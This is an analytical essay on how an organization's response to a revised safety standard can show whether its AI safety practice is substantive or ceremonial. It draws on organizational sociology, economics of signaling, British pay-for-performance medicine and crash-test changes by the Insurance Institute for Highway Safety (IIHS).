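# What an organization's response to a revised standard shows about its AI safety practice

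## What is the difference between safety practice and checklist compliance?

A safety standard is a written set of requirements for judging an organization. It can be a law, a voluntary code, the criteria of a rating scheme, or a company's own published policy. Some organizations meet a standard by doing work that lowers the risk in question, and would do at least part of that work without the standard. This is substantive practice. Others arrange whatever an assessor will look at and leave their daily work roughly as it was. Sociologists call this ceremonial or symbolic compliance, and the everyday name is checklist compliance. Most large organizations probably do some of both.

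Two companies that build advanced AI systems may hold the same certificate, or publish safety policies with nearly the same headings, yet treat safety differently. At one, an engineer who finds a dangerous capability the week before a launch can delay it, while at the other the finding is only filed. Outsiders usually see only the outcome of the assessment, so they can't tell the two companies apart. One way to distinguish them is to watch what each does when the standard changes, since a company that has only learned the old checklist then has to learn a new one. That inference is less simple than it sounds, and it relies on older work on why a gap opens between an organization's paperwork and what it does.

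### Why organizations adopt structures they do not inspect

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), a theoretical article in sociology, distinguishes an organization's formal structure, meaning its offices, positions, programs and policies, from what its people do all day. The prevailing theory held that organizations build elaborate structures to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan added that organizations also build them to gain legitimacy. Courts, funders, customers and the public expect a responsible organization to have certain things, such as a personnel department or a safety program. An organization that has them gains support and protection from blame, whether or not they improve the work. One of the article's examples is the No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Another is the econometric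 analysis of a plan. Even if no one reads or believes it, the analysis reassures investors beforehand, and managers can point to it as proof that they were prudent if the plan fails.

Structures that organizations adopt for these reasons cause internal problems. The rules are general, so a curriculum that the government requires may not suit the children in a particular classroom. Rules from different sources also contradict each other. An organization could refuse the rules and lose support, or it could admit that its structure does not fit its work and lose legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan expect most organizations to keep the structure but not follow it in their work. They call this decoupling, a term now used for any gap between an organization's formal policy and what it does.

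Decoupling also explains why such organizations avoid evaluating themselves. Managers want to know whether a structure is working if it exists to get work done, but when it exists to reassure people, a close check "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency", in Meyer and Rowan's words. So managers hand activities over to professionals whom they do not supervise closely, keep goals vague, and prefer figures that cannot embarrass them. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and try to ignore cure rates. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies also accept credentials at face value, because trust is more stable than inspection. Meyer and Rowan do not regard any of this as fraud. They note that staff who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and they take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve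 society worse.

If Meyer and Rowan are right, the two AI companies will resemble each other on paper, since organizations in one industry borrow from the same sources, but their actual practice may vary a great deal. The gap between paper and practice should be wider where outsiders find the product hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one at a time, with high school graduates, whom nobody can easily declare defective. Protection against rare and severe AI accidents seems much more like the graduate than the car, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the precautions were good. If so, decoupling should be common in AI safety. But this is a prediction from a theory. The 1977 article contains six propositions, some illustrations and suggestions for further studies, but no measurements.

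Later fieldwork suggests that a gap between policy and practice is weak evidence of bad faith, because managers don't always create it on purpose. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it.

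### Policies that people follow and that do not work

An organization can also carry out its policy in full without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means-ends decoupling. They argue that it has become more common and more important, but is obscured by the usual view of decoupling as a gap between policy and practice.

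Suppose an AI company promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If it skips the tests when a launch is near, it breaks its own policy. If it runs every test on schedule, but the tests are quizzes whose scores have little to do with what a novice could achieve in a laboratory, it follows the policy and still learns little about the danger. In the second case, the company would pass an honest inspection, and its staff may be entirely sincere.

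Bromley and Powell expect this wherever it is unclear how means relate to ends but outsiders still demand monitoring. They name three consequences: internal structures grow more complex, reform becomes perpetual, and organizations often divert resources from their core goal. Perpetual reform makes revisions hard to interpret, because a company that rewrites its safety policy every few months may be learning quickly or may have no way to tell whether the last version worked.

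### How judges and auditors come to accept the structure

Ceremonial compliance matters more because the people who enforce standards often mistake it for real compliance. The best evidence comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do, and employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. These spread until they looked like the normal way to obey the law, and employers' lawyers then pointed to them in court. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, call this process legal endogeneity, because the regulated organizations end up supplying the content of the rule that regulates them. In a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999, they found that judges became increasingly willing to infer from the mere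 presence of such structures that no discrimination had occurred. Judges did so most when plaintiffs had little power and when the law required a ruling on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examines judicial opinions to see who won. It counts a judge as deferring only if the judge ignored the quality of the structure, paid it lip service, or admitted that the structure was defective and relied on it anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee accused her immediate supervisor of harassment. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor and gave no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged that reporting rule but still found for the company, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do". In *McDowell v. Mississippi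 Power & Light* (1986), the court did not defer. The company had refused a woman a promotion and defended the decision with its rule against nepotism. The judges examined both the rule and how the company used it. The company had ignored the rule for many men whose wives worked there and had not mentioned it to the plaintiff until she complained, and her promotion would not have broken it.

Across the sample, employers were much more likely to win outright when judges deferred, and the difference was larger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor plaintiffs. Deference may not have caused these wins. A judge who has already decided for the employer may cite the company's policy as a convenient reason, and it is hard to tell fully from a written opinion whether the policy persuaded the judge. Either way, the policy helped the employer in court without having been shown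 to be good.

An audit can also change the thing it examines. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argues that organizations increasingly formalize their performance so that somebody can audit it. Audits bring their own values into the organization, often with unintended and dysfunctional results. The London School of Economics, where Power is a professor of accounting, similarly describes his finding that organizations introduced quantitative measures to become "auditable" and "inspectable". A safety team under this kind of pressure would drift toward work that leaves a record, such as completing tests. A long argument that ends with an engineer dropping a bad idea may do more for safety, but it usually leaves no record.

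Critics of Power's thesis have asked what mechanism makes such effects persist. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers that it is the audit trail: people routinely leave documents for a later checker, and over time this routine forms their habits.

### When ceremony turns into substance

A safety structure set up for show can still come to affect decisions. Even if a company hires a safety team to please a regulator, many of the people on it will care about safety. They sit in meetings, see information that outsiders don't, and can cite the company's published promises when a colleague wants to cut corners. After some years, the company may actually hold a launch until they approve it.

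Hallett (2010), in *The Myth Incarnate*, followed an urban elementary school for two years. Accountability there had been an ideal only loosely connected to the classroom, until it became a set of demands on how teachers taught. Hallett calls this process recoupling, and the teachers described it as turmoil. One school proves little about companies, but the case suggests that real enforcement of a new standard can look worse from outside than ceremonial compliance. A company in upheaval after a revision may be replacing hollow compliance with real compliance.

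Recoupling can also last only as long as the observation. Duncan examined how school principals carried out state-required teacher evaluations. To spare teachers stress, principals often let them put on what Duncan calls a "dog and pony show" for the formal observation, with a lesson that matched district policy but differed from their usual teaching.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on symbolic civil rights, lists why some structures gain influence while others remain symbolic as a question for future research. The employment literature offers a partial answer. Employers often gave their equal-opportunity officers no real authority to change discriminatory behavior, as Krieger and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work, and common measures such as diversity training did little for women and minorities. Agreements with a federal agency that set goals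 and timetables for hiring or promotion, and held the employer accountable for them, did increase the number of women and minority managers. Authority and checkable targets seem to matter more than how sincerely a company set up the structure.

### Frontier safety frameworks

The main formal structure in AI safety is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced models for and what it does when it finds them. Its core is a set of if-then promises. A typical promise sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must have certain protections in place. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. Others limit what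 users can get out of the model. If the protections are not ready, the company holds back the release, and in some frameworks it also stops development. The rest covers how hard testers will try to draw out the model's full abilities, how often they will test, who oversees the process, and how the company may change the policy.

The research organization METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company framework followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one, and by then a California law required large developers to write, publish and follow one. All twelve frameworks included protections at release, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates.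 Nine set capability thresholds, eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests.

The promises that could cost a company most are thus among the less common ones. A skeptic would expect that, but it may also be because a couple of the twelve companies wrote their frameworks largely around the risks of particular uses. In any case, METR compared documents, so the two companies imagined at the start of this section would receive identical marks.

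In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) used a simulation, with no real firms, to study how AI frameworks can fail after adoption. They tested a general risk-management guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by having a language model play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person who runs the system. Each role faced three hard cases with each of two AI systems, and five runs of every combination gave 120 responses, which a language model then scored. The simulated staff had little trouble turning the guide into activity suited to their own jobs. They had more difficulty getting a warning to someone with the authority to act and getting a correction back. Simons and Broniatowski say that the simulation does not predict how real people would behave, but they found the weak point in about the same place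 as the employment research did.

### What a natural experiment adds

Documents and certificates don't show whether an organization practices safety or only completes a checklist, and few outsiders can watch the work itself. Researchers in other fields who cannot run an experiment often look for a natural experiment, a change they did not arrange that lets them compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The classic case is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same neighborhoods, and one had moved its intake up the Thames, away from the city's sewage. Snow compared deaths among the two companies' customers and found far more among those whose company had not moved its intake.

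A revision to a safety standard might serve as that kind of change for AI companies. This idea combines the gap between written policy and practice from organizational sociology, the warning about assessors from research on courts and audits, and the comparison from the study of natural experiments. None of the works above evaluates an AI company by how it responded to a revised standard, and no published study appears to carry out the whole test.

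## Why would changing a standard reveal what a fixed one hides?

A revision can distinguish a careful company from one that has only learned the checklist, but only while the new version contains requirements that neither company has prepared for. Simple arithmetic shows how strong that evidence could be and how easily it weakens.

### Two labs with the same score

Suppose a standard is a list of required items, and an assessor marks each one pass or fail. Let s be the chance that a company's existing practice already meets an item. If it doesn't, the company can still try to pass by writing the missing policy or running the missing test, and e is the chance that this succeeds. The pass rate on items the company knows about is therefore s + (1 − s)e. If nobody at the company foresaw an item, the company can pass only if its existing practice already meets it, so the pass rate is s. The difference,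 (1 − s)e, is the new-item gap, which measures how much of the company's score depends on knowing the list.

Lab A's ordinary work meets 80% of the items (s = 0.8) and its staff fix half of the rest (e = 0.5), so it passes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. Lab B's ordinary work meets only 20% (s = 0.2), but its very good compliance team fixes 87.5% of the rest (e = 0.875), so it passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875, which is also 90%. If both labs had time to prepare, a list of a thousand similar items wouldn't help an assessor tell them apart, since each would pass about 900. But if new items arrive without warning, Lab A should pass 80% of them and Lab B 20%.

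With only ten new items, luck matters too. A lab of A's type is four times as likely to pass each item as one of B's type (0.8 against 0.2), and a B-type is four times as likely to fail it, so passes and failures cancel one for one. Seven passes and three failures leave a surplus of four passes, which favors an A-type by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1. Six passes favor it by 16 to 1, and five favor neither type. Someone who thought beforehand that one lab in ten was like A should put the odds that this lab is like A at about 28 to 1 after seven passes.

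These figures are invented, and real companies don't come in two types. The closest published work to the model is in research on school testing. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) sets out a way to tell meaningful gains in scores from inflated ones. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) builds on it and treats a test as a collection of elements of performance. Some of the elements that matter to the conclusion people want to draw appear in the test, while others that matter just as much never do. Other elements, such as familiarity with a particular question format, affect the score but don't matter to that conclusion.

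Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways to inflate a score without cheating. Reallocation moves effort from what the test leaves out to what it covers, while coaching teaches incidental details of the test. A lab that moved engineers from an unlisted danger to a listed one would be reallocating and would reduce the listed danger, whereas learning which phrases earn a mark would be coaching and would reduce no danger. Both raise e, and the new-item gap can't show which one occurred. A wide gap therefore shows that a lab's score depends on knowing the list, but not that its safety work is empty.

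### Why preparation costs something, and to whom

The model has separate numbers for s and e, but the same engineers may produce both. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, rewarding those tasks changes where the worker's attention goes as well as how hard the worker tries. One of their examples is home remodeling. Delays are common and a bonus for finishing on time would be easy to add to the contract, yet homeowners rarely offer one. If speed and careful work draw on the same pool of attention and the homeowner can measure only speed, they argue, any bonus for speed pulls all of the contractor's attention away from care. A flat fee is better, because the contractor doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work and will divide that time as the homeowner asks. This unrewarded work is roughly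 what s stands for.

Tasks can also help each other. In the general version of the theory, the best reward for the measured task rises and falls with B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how much extra work on the unmeasured task raises the cost of doing still more of it, and C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other. The reward should be smaller when C₁₂ is positive, because the tasks compete, and larger when it is negative, because they support each other. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons probably builds tools and skills useful against dangers nobody has listed, but filling in a long disclosure form probably doesn't. A standard made mostly of forms could therefore lower s on everything outside it, and a lab might fail the new items partly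 because the old ones took up its time.

British family medicine offers some evidence on how large this effect is. In 2004 the National Health Service began paying family practices for their results on a published list of more than 150 indicators, the Quality and Outcomes Framework. These payments made up 20 to 25% of the practices' income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. For 19 kinds of care that the scheme never paid for, the median result was exactly on its earlier trend after one year and 1.9 percentage points below it after three. That is a small loss, and all 19 figures come from a single study. Some other studies found the opposite, that paid activities such as advice on giving up smoking spread to patients the payments didn't cover.

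Whether an outsider can learn anything from a visible action depends on who finds the action harder to take. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers employers who can't see how productive an applicant is but can see the applicant's education. In a simple example, some applicants will produce 1 and the rest 2, and an amount of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else, the less productive group will forgo that education only if the level is above 1, and the more productive group will get it only if the level is below 2. Between those limits, employers can identify the more productive applicants perfectly, even if education makes no one more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn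 nothing from it.

A careless lab may be able to publish a safety policy almost as easily as a careful one, since both can hire people who write well. If so, the policy is a poor signal. An unforeseen requirement is harder for the careless lab to meet, because it has to build something in a hurry, while the careful lab only has to show what it already does. Spence separates signals, which people can alter, from indices such as age, which they can't. A lab's practice is an index on the day an unforeseen requirement takes effect, but it becomes a signal again a few months later, once the lab has had time to change it.

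Spence's theory fits AI safety less well in another respect. In his model, employers eventually learn how productive their recruits are and correct any wrong beliefs about diplomas. People who assess safety rarely get that feedback, so they can trust an uninformative document for years, as the American judges did with antidiscrimination policies.

### What weakens the evidence

The ratio of 256 to 1 holds only if each new item is independent evidence. Ten questions about training data are not independent if one lawyer decides whether the lab will disclose anything on the subject. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which the scores within a group are perfectly correlated and the whole group counts as one observation. Ten passes from such a group would favor an A-type by only 4 to 1, whereas ten independent passes would favor it by more than a million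 to 1.

Most cases lie in between. Survey researchers adjust for them with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models for cultural values, gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation among them. Dividing n by the design effect gives a rough count of independent items. With ten items and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the ten count as about 2.7 independent items. If the four surplus passes shrink in the same proportion, which is only an approximation, the ratio of 256 to 1 falls to about 4.5 to 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 brings it below 20 to 1.

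Small samples are another problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of testing language models, advises against the usual error formulas for fewer than a few hundred datapoints, and few revisions would supply that many new items. There are also few companies to compare. *GYROval* puts the actual false alarm rate at 8 to 12%, rather than the nominal 5%, for studies that rank 11 to 20 language models. A study of a dozen AI companies would presumably have a similar problem.

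New items may also be harder, perhaps because the people who revise a standard tend to add what companies have been neglecting. Suppose every lab passes half as many new items as the model predicts, so that the true rates are 40% for Lab A and 10% for Lab B. If Lab A then passes four out of ten, an observer who still expects 80% and 20% will conclude that the evidence favors a B-type by 16 to 1. With the correct rates, the same result favors an A-type by about 22 to 1. This is the most dangerous of the errors because it can reverse the conclusion and still leave the observer fairly sure of it.

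Comparing labs that face the same items at the same time helps a good deal. Lab A has fallen by 50 points and Lab B by 80, so their order is still right even though nobody knows how much harder the items are. Koretz and Béguin recommend something similar for schools when the old and new questions can't be put on a common scale. The analyst asks whether the gap between old and new questions is larger in some schools than in others, instead of how large it is. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares changes across groups and so removes whatever affects all of them equally.

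The last problem is advance notice. If both labs see the new items early enough to do all their usual preparation, both score 90% again and the revision doesn't help tell them apart. If they have time for only half of it, Lab A's pass rate is 85% and Lab B's is 55%. Seven passes out of ten, which favored an A-type lab by 256 to 1 when the items were a surprise, now very slightly favor a B-type. Even nine passes would favor an A-type by only 17 to 1. The British doctors knew the indicators during a preparatory year before the payments began, and Ho and colleagues note that performance on some of them departed from its earlier trend that year. The "before" measurement therefore has to be taken before the announcement, because by the time the rule takes effect, organizations may already have prepared for it.

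Keeping secret which requirements will be checked can reduce compliance. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exam questions to police on a road. If drivers don't know where the police are, they obey the limit everywhere when the expected fine exceeds what they gain by speeding, and otherwise they speed everywhere. If they do know, they slow down only where the police are. Suppose a standard has 100 requirements, each costing a lab 1 unit to meet, and the fine for being caught without one is 5. If an inspector secretly checks ten, the expected fine is 0.5 per unmet requirement, and a lab that cares only about cost will ignore all 100. If the inspector names the ten in advance, the lab will meet those ten. With thirty secret checks, the expected fine rises to 1.5, and the lab will meet all 100. An agency with few inspectors may therefore have good reason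 to publish the list of what it will check, although doing so gives up what a surprise would have revealed.

Lazear's argument also shows a weakness in the model. A lab that expects frequent surprise checks will meet requirements it has never seen, just to avoid penalties. It will have a high s and pass the new items, but nobody will know whether it would do the work for its own reasons until the checks stop.

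### Six kinds of revision

Adding requirements is only one way to revise a standard. The table gives predictions, based on the reasoning so far, for six kinds of change. "A" is a company whose practice is mostly substantive, and "B" is one that mostly just does what the standard lists.

| Change | At once | After a year | Once attention has moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement added | A passes most new items with work it already does; B fails most | Both pass | A still does the work; B does what someone still checks |
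| Requirement tightened | A mostly clears the new line; B, which aimed at the old one, falls short | Both clear it | A keeps a margin; B slips if nobody measures |
| Requirement reworded, same substance | Neither changes its work; B fails where it had learned the old wording | Both have new paperwork and the same work as before | No further change |
| Requirement removed | A keeps what it finds useful; B stops, starting with what costs most | A has dropped only what didn't help; B has little left | A carries on; B has lost the staff and tools as well |
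| Standard replaced, no enforcement | A adopts what fits its work, perhaps slowly; B announces adoption or waits | A has changed some of its work; B has a new document | A corrects the policy as it learns; B leaves it alone |
| Same rules, checked differently | A's result barely moves; B's falls | B has learned the new check and catches up | A carries on; B does only what the current check can detect |

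A third kind of company has neglected safety, knows it, and means to improve. On the day of the revision, it fails the new items just as B does, and like Hallett's school, it may look worse for months while people reorganize their work. Only the last column of the table distinguishes it from a company whose compliance is ceremonial, so someone who judges by the first round of results will often misclassify the sincere company.

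Long follow-up also matters because early gains can shrink. When the British scheme began paying for an indicator, recorded quality in the median case was 6.1 percentage points above the earlier trend after one year, but only 0.7 points above it after three. This would fit with attention having moved on, but Ho and colleagues point out that many indicators were already improving before the payments and were approaching their ceiling. Part of the apparent fade may therefore come from assuming that the old trend would have continued.

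When a revision tightens a threshold, the spread of results around the old threshold can be more informative than the pass rate. Companies that work to a threshold tend to stop just past it. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings that counted toward a British medical practice's payment were at the payment target and systematically lower than readings at other times of the year. Many such results would fail a tighter limit, but the change would have little effect on a company whose results were spread well beyond the old one.

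A tougher requirement isn't always more revealing. In Spence's example, if employers ask for an education level of 0.5, everyone gets it, so employers can't tell the more productive group from the less productive one. Raising the level to 1.5 separates the two groups. Raising it again to 1.9 burdens the productive group further, but employers learn nothing new. A safety standard that keeps demanding longer documents could likewise burden careful labs without revealing anything more about them.

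A change of wording is useful mainly as a check on the method. Koretz and Béguin suggest adding questions to a school test that cover the same content in an unfamiliar style. Students who understand the content should still do well on these questions, unlike students who learned only the style. Similarly, a lab that really runs a test should be able to show it under any heading, although it may need a few weeks to update its paperwork. If an analyst finds that companies did much more safety work after a purely verbal change, something else probably caused the increase and may also explain their response to the other revisions.

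A new method of inspection has an advantage over a new requirement, because no company can complain that an unchanged rule has become harder to meet. Suppose assessors used to read a lab's policy on halting a launch, and now interview the engineers who would have to use it. Lab B's staff may never have heard of the policy. But interviewers may also be stricter than assessors who only read the policy, so this comparison too needs several labs.

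A new version that nobody enforces provides a different test, which is whether a company adopts the expensive parts when it could safely leave them out. Early adoption proves little if it requires only an announcement.

### Why removal is a different test

When someone removes a requirement and nothing else rewards the work, e falls to zero for that item. The pass rate should then fall from s + (1 − s)e to s, a drop equal to the new-item gap. Because this compares an item with itself, nobody has to guess whether a new item is harder than an old one. Advance notice is also less of a problem, since a company gains nothing by preparing for a check that is about to disappear.

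In April 2016 Scotland abolished the incentive payments to family doctors while England kept them, and Scotland went on collecting some of the data for three years. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) compared the two countries on 16 indicators in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*. The largest drop was in care plans for people with serious mental illness, which a practice recorded by ticking a box. After three years Scotland was 40.2 percentage points lower on this indicator than if it had followed England. Foot checks for people with diabetes were 22.8 points lower, and blood pressure control was 10 to 19 points lower, depending on the condition. Flu vaccination and drugs to prevent blood clots showed no statistically significant difference.

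Treating all the Scottish practices as one organization gives rough estimates of the model's numbers. The share of patients with a recorded care plan fell from 64.9% in the first year of data to 24.3% in the last, which implies an s of about 0.24 and an e of about 0.54. Use of the anti-clotting drugs in people with heart disease fell only from 91.7% to 90.1%, which implies an s of about 0.90. These estimates suggest that doctors prescribed the drugs because they thought patients needed them, but recorded care plans largely because they were paid to.

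It is much less clear whether they also stopped making the care plans. The computer records a prescription automatically, but a doctor who makes a care plan can write it in the notes and leave the box empty. Morales and colleagues think that much of the decline was probably in documentation, and that the effect on actual care was probably small and negative. If an AI company stopped publishing its test results after a rule lapsed, it would be similarly unclear whether it had also stopped testing.

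Removing a standard also reveals s as it is after the standard has affected it, which may differ from what it was before. Ho and colleagues compared similar indicators for which they had data on both the start and the end of payments. Three years after the payments began, the median gain was 1.4 points, and three years after they ended, the median loss was 3.9. The researchers suggest that the money may have weakened doctors' own motivation to maintain quality. If that is right, some practices that looked ceremonial in 2019 might have looked substantive before 2004. But the indicators were not all identical, so the difference between gain and loss is only suggestive.

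A more practical obstacle is that people usually stop measuring something when they stop requiring it. Scotland was unusual in continuing to measure, and Morales and colleagues recommend that other schemes do the same for a period after withdrawing a requirement.

Some requirements deserve to be dropped, so abandoning one isn't always a sign that compliance was ceremonial. The British scheme dropped almost all of its indicators about how a practice was organized, and many about routine processes that people had come to see as ineffective and unnecessary. A doctor who kept following them would have had less time for patients. Health officials in Tower Hamlets, in east London, let practices leave the national scheme without losing money if they joined a local one that promoted more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024)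 reports that 29 of 36 practices left, and that results on the old indicators fell slightly but measurably. Those practices may have been neglecting their patients a little, or spending the time on something better. We can't tell which from the old indicators, because they cover only what the practices were allowed to stop doing.

The number of requirements a company drops is a poor measure of how seriously it takes safety. If a revision removes ten requirements, five useful and five useless, Lab A might drop the five useless ones and Lab B the five most expensive, and their counts would be the same. An analyst has to judge which requirements reduced risk, preferably in writing and before looking at what the companies did. That judgment will sometimes be open to dispute, especially in AI, where people still disagree about which tests are worth running. A company may also keep a requirement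 just for show, if it is cheap and looks good in an annual report.

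## What happened when crash tests and school tests were changed?

Researchers can seldom give an organization a test that it hasn't prepared for and that is about as hard as one it has passed. Crash-test engineers in the United States did so with seven cars in 2016. Education researchers did something similar in 1990, in a school district that had changed its test a few years earlier.

### The same crash on the other side

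The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, crashes new cars and rates each one good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its ratings have no legal force, but carmakers compete for its safety awards. In its oldest frontal test, from 1995, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012 virtually all cars earned a good rating in that test, yet people in them still died in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured the driver were small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner of the car hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The institute therefore added a test in which 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour.

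Only about 10% of the cars earned a good rating at first, and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). This is weak evidence about how carmakers had been working, because the new crash was harder as well as unfamiliar. The barrier misses most of the structure that protects people in other frontal crashes. The result was similar when IIHS made its side-impact test more severe in 2021. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test*.

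Carmakers responded to the small overlap test by redesigning their cars. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) identified three strategies: reinforcing the compartment where people sit, adding fender structures that absorb energy, and adding structures that catch the barrier and push the car sideways. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

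All of these ratings came from crashes on the driver's side. To find out how a front passenger would fare, the institute's engineers crashed seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings, on the passenger side at the same speed. They judged each car on how well the compartment kept its shape, what injuries the sensors in a dummy predicted, and how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement (Mueller and Nolan, 2016, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*). The results below come from IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

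| Vehicle | Driver side | Passenger side (provisional) | Passenger side compared with driver side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Virtually the same structure; airbag problem |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
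| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; door opened |

Six of the seven cars got a lower rating on the passenger side, but only four, the RAV4, Rogue, Forester and CX-5, were clearly weaker there. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, and it lost its good rating because a dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences in the CR-V and the Tucson were small enough to be normal variation between tests. They might also come from the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals, which can brace the driver's side of any car.

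When the engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue differed. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used a different material or a few extra millimeters of thickness on the driver's side only, which an inspector can't detect by eye.

The engineers also ran the older 40% test on the passenger sides of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both cars did about as well as on the driver's side and would have earned a good rating. The RAV4 had done worst of the seven in the small overlap test, but this result makes it hard to believe that Toyota simply built weak passenger sides. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, attributed the result to tests in other countries. Many models sell worldwide, and in countries where the driver sits on the right, testers hit that side. No other organization ran the small overlap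 test, so carmakers had less reason to strengthen both sides against it. Two cars are too few to confirm this explanation, and carmakers had also had two decades to adapt to the older test.

David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, didn't think the carmakers had gamed the test by starting with the driver's side. Every car on the road has a driver, but many carry no passenger. If carmakers could improve more models quickly that way, Zuby said, "we encouraged them to do that in the short term". He hoped they would protect both sides equally over time. The gap still mattered, because more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

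### Once the passenger side counted

The institute announced in June 2016 that it might start rating the passenger side, and it published the first official ratings in October 2017. This time 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, one was acceptable and two were marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None had a poor or marginal structure. Mueller thought that some manufacturers had been "paying attention" to the 2016 announcement. Many of the cars had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed for the new test and for another the government was considering. Carmakers had sixteen months' notice, so the 2017 ratings weren't a surprise test. The cars were also newer and of a different type, so the two sets of results aren't a clean before-and-after comparison.

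Some kinds of vehicle took longer to improve. WCBI's *See how 8 popular SUV models fared in crash tests* reports that only three of the eight midsize SUVs the institute tested in 2018 earned a good rating, and that the Ford Explorer and Jeep Grand Cherokee were rated poor. Besides the airbag problems, some models had "serious deficiencies" in their structure, according to Zuby, who is quoted in Gray (2018), *Ford Explorer and Jeep Grand Cherokee Both Got “Poor” Marks*. In 2019, five of 11 pickups were still marginal and one was poor, according to Automotive World. IIHS (2026) reports that nearly every vehicle the institute tested was good on both sides by 2023, and that the institute combined the two tests into a single rating in 2024.

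Results could also differ a good deal within one company, so judging a company by a single car could mislead. Subaru's Outback was among the best cars in the 2017 tests, while its Forester kept the marginal rating it received in the 2016 trial through the 2018 model year.

The narrow changes to the driver's side did protect drivers. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight. Federal crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so this figure covers all frontal crashes. The benefit is probably larger in the crashes the test imitates. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s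 crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that improvement on the driver-side test had saved about 3,600 lives by 2024.

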